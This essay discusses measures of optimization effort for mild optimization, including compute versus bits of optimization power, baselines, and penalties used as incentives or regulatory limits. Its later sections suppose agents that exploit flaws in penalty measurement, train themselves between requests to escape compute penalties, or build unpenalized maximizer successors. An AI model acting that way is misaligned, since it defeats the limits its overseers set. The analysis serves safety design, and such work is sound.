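The page *Mild optimization* supports counting work done outside the decision, but its rules concern work that the agent causes. It would count against an agent both the helpers it builds and any optimizers it lets form inside itself or in its surroundings, though an agent that builds a mild helper might still qualify as mild. Training, however, is usually work that developers do to produce the agent, and the agent has no say in it.

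Even if training ought to count, compute is a crude measure of it, as vBoN showed. A developer who wastes half of a training run spends twice the compute it needed, without making the network optimize any harder.

### Optimization power in bits

A measure could ignore computation and look at how unusual the results are. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and find the probability of doing at least as well without any optimization. If $p$ is the distribution of outcomes without the agent's influence, the optimization power of outcome $x$ is

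$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \Pr_{y \sim p}\big[\,y \text{ is at least as good as } x\,\big].$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well is one quarter and the score is 2 bits. To score an action, one averages over the outcomes it might lead to.

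The main attraction is that it makes no difference whether the search took place during training or at the moment of decision. In the ticket game, a plan with the number $x$ scores $-\log_2(1-x)$ bits, if the comparison is always with the untrained agent's random plans:

| Agent | Average number of plans considered | Average charge for thinking | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first random plan | 1 | 0.02 | 1.4 bits |
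| Untrained, stops at 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 | 3.8 bits |
| Trained, each plan the best of 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 10.8 bits |

The score in bits distinguishes the first agent in the table from the last, which measures of compute spent per decision cannot do. An agent that does not optimize at all still averages 1.4 bits, because the score is never negative and so bad luck cannot cancel out good luck.

Yudkowsky did not intend the number to measure effort. *Measuring Optimization Power* says that the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had to write the program only once, while the program has to optimize every game separately. If an obvious program solves many problems, a person who sees it will be no more impressed by all the solutions together than by the writing of the program. One commenter later used "power" for the effect an observer can see and "effort" for the work a particular search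 method does. Power may be the more useful measure for mild optimization, because a proxy fails when the results are extreme, however little work it took to reach them.

### What to compare the results with

To calculate the bits, one must first decide what would have happened without optimization. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the first scores vastly more bits. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so the same action by the same agent can have different scores. The reader thought choosing the right comparison was essentially the whole problem.

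Another reader worried that the score depends on what the observer knows. Someone who understands a chess program completely is not surprised when it wins, so the win would seem to score zero bits. The usual reply is that the score measures how surprising the win would be if no optimizer were present, whatever the observer believes.

The agent's preferences are also hard to identify, because any sequence of 30 coin flips could be exactly what some mind wanted. Yudkowsky proposes crediting a system with a goal only if doing so shortens the overall description of what it does, including the description of the goal. That works for a chess program but could be hard to apply to a language model that does thousands of different tasks.

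A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* finds that defining optimization by a ranking alone is quite limiting. In the paperclip example, an agent that raises its certainty from 99.9% to 99.9999% gains almost no value but can move far up the ranking.

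Nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to account for how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried measuring every outcome from the worst one, but adding a disaster that can never happen then changes the scores of real outcomes. It also examined a proposal by John Wentworth in which the extra bits equal the extra expected utility, so doubling the utility scale doubles the bits even though the preferences are the same. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, lists properties that a good measure should have. One proposal it discusses gives up one of them, that an action's score is the average of its outcomes' scores, to satisfy the rest.

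These problems are smaller when the measure covers pressure on one known proxy. Suppose a developer has trained a language model against a reward model. An auditor could have the original model write 1,000 answers to a prompt, score them with the reward model, and count how many score at least as high as the trained model's answer to the same prompt. If 10 do, the measure is $\log_2(1000/10)$, or about 6.6 bits. An equally high-scoring answer picked from many drafts at run time would get the same number. With 1,000 answers, the test cannot measure much more than 10 bits. It also does not show whether the extra pressure made the answer worse, because that depends on the reward model.

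An auditor who uses bits does not have to add up training compute, but still has to decide how much of the training the number should reflect, because that depends on the comparison chosen. The 6.6 bits leave out everything the original model learned before the developer trained it against the reward model. Compared with random strings of letters, almost any sensible answer would score hundreds of bits, nearly all of them from that earlier training.

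### An incentive, a limit and a description

A measure of effort can have several uses, and whether it should include training depends on which one a designer has in mind.

If the measure is part of the agent's own goal, only things the agent can still change will affect its choices. Past training compute $T$ is fixed, so including it does nothing useful and could even do harm. If an agent were penalized $T/d$ for its $d$-th decision, but only when that decision mattered to it, it would have a reason to make many trivial decisions before an important one.

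Charging for per-decision compute does not keep a trained agent mild either, as the ticket game showed. Charging for bits works better in that game. At 0.1 per bit, the best net result comes from a plan with the number

$$x = 1 - \frac{0.1}{\ln 2} \approx 0.856.$$

That plan is worth about 0.58 after the penalty, while a plan at 0.999 is worth almost nothing. This holds before and after training, as long as plans are still compared with the untrained agent's plans. A trained agent would therefore do better to choose a plan weaker than its best.

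In practice, such an agent would try as hard as it could to keep its measured bits low, so the penalty on bits is itself a proxy that the agent optimizes. *Mild optimization* describes the same problem with agents designed to have a low impact on the world. An agent that drives its side effects as close to zero as possible may do strange things, and it will have a strong incentive to exploit any flaw in how the designer measures them.

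A measure used to limit what developers may build has to include training, because developers choose how to divide the work between training and decision time before they start. At the exchange rate Jones found in Hex, if a rule cut per-decision compute to a fifteenth, a developer would train ten times as long to reach the same strength. With a limit on training alone, the developer could search more at decision time instead. A regulator would need to limit both, and to count the compute used by the searches and teacher models that produced the training data. The regulator would not need to divide training compute among decisions, since the developer controls the total.

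If overseers of a finished system added its full training compute to the compute for each move, the total would hide how much search improves the system's performance, which matters most when they are deciding whether to let it search. For AlphaGo Zero, the totals for the network alone and for the same network with a search of 1,600 evaluations differ by about one part in six billion, yet the version with search was rated 2,130 points higher.

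It is better to report the quantities separately. Testing the system at several levels of per-decision compute shows how much its behaviour depends on that compute. Bits relative to an earlier model show how strongly training pushed the system towards a particular score. Total training compute is less useful for understanding behaviour than knowing where the training data came from. If Millidge is right, a network trained on human writing should be easier to predict than one trained on the results of its own search, even if both took the same amount of compute to train.

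### Agents that train themselves or a successor

Training compute is already spent from an agent's point of view only if somebody else trained the agent. Once an agent can decide to start a training run, the run is one of the plans it can choose, and penalizing the compute used in that run can change what the agent does.

In the ticket game at 0.02 per plan, an untrained agent nets 0.80 per decision and a trained one nets 0.979. If the agent could train itself by solving 10,000 practice problems, considering 1,000 plans for each, training would cost 200,000 at the same charge. The agent would recover that cost after about 1.1 million decisions. An agent that expected to make two million would therefore train itself and then produce highly optimized plans from the start. Raising the charge tenfold would delay the break-even point only to about 4.6 million decisions, because a higher charge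 also makes avoiding later planning more valuable.

If the penalty covered only the compute used to answer requests, the agent could train between requests without being penalized and would have an immediate reason to do so. A penalty on compute must therefore include any training that the agent starts. Even then, the agent would only wait until the benefit of training outweighed the penalty. To keep its optimization mild after that, the designer would still need something like the penalty on bits, measured against a baseline that the agent cannot reset by retraining.

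A successor is harder to deal with because it may have a different goal and no penalty on effort. *Mild optimization* suggests counting the successor's optimizing power against the agent that built it. It also notes that a quantilizer has some protection, because it isn't as willing to build a maximizer as to do anything else. If one in 10,000 actions in its starting distribution builds a maximizer, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will build one at most 1% of the time. That limit applies to a single choice, and the risk adds up over many choices.

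It is also unclear which creations should count. The page points out that even a thermostat forces part of the world into a particular state. Excluding such devices would let an agent add a lot of optimization without building anything that looks like a second agent, but counting all of them would make almost any useful work look like strong optimization. A thermostat that keeps a room within a one-degree range, when the temperature could otherwise be anywhere in a 30-degree range, scores about 5 bits at any given moment. Over 1,000 independent moments it would score nearly 5,000 bits, far more than the trained agent in the ticket game gets for one decision.

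Some agents learn continuously, so every search also improves their weights. Labiosa and Hanna's agent, for example, trained on the actions from each call to its planner. A meter that runs from such an agent's first day records all of that computation but assigns each search to the decision that prompted it, so later decisions, which use the results, appear to take almost no effort. The lifetime total is correct except that it omits any training the agent received before the meter started.
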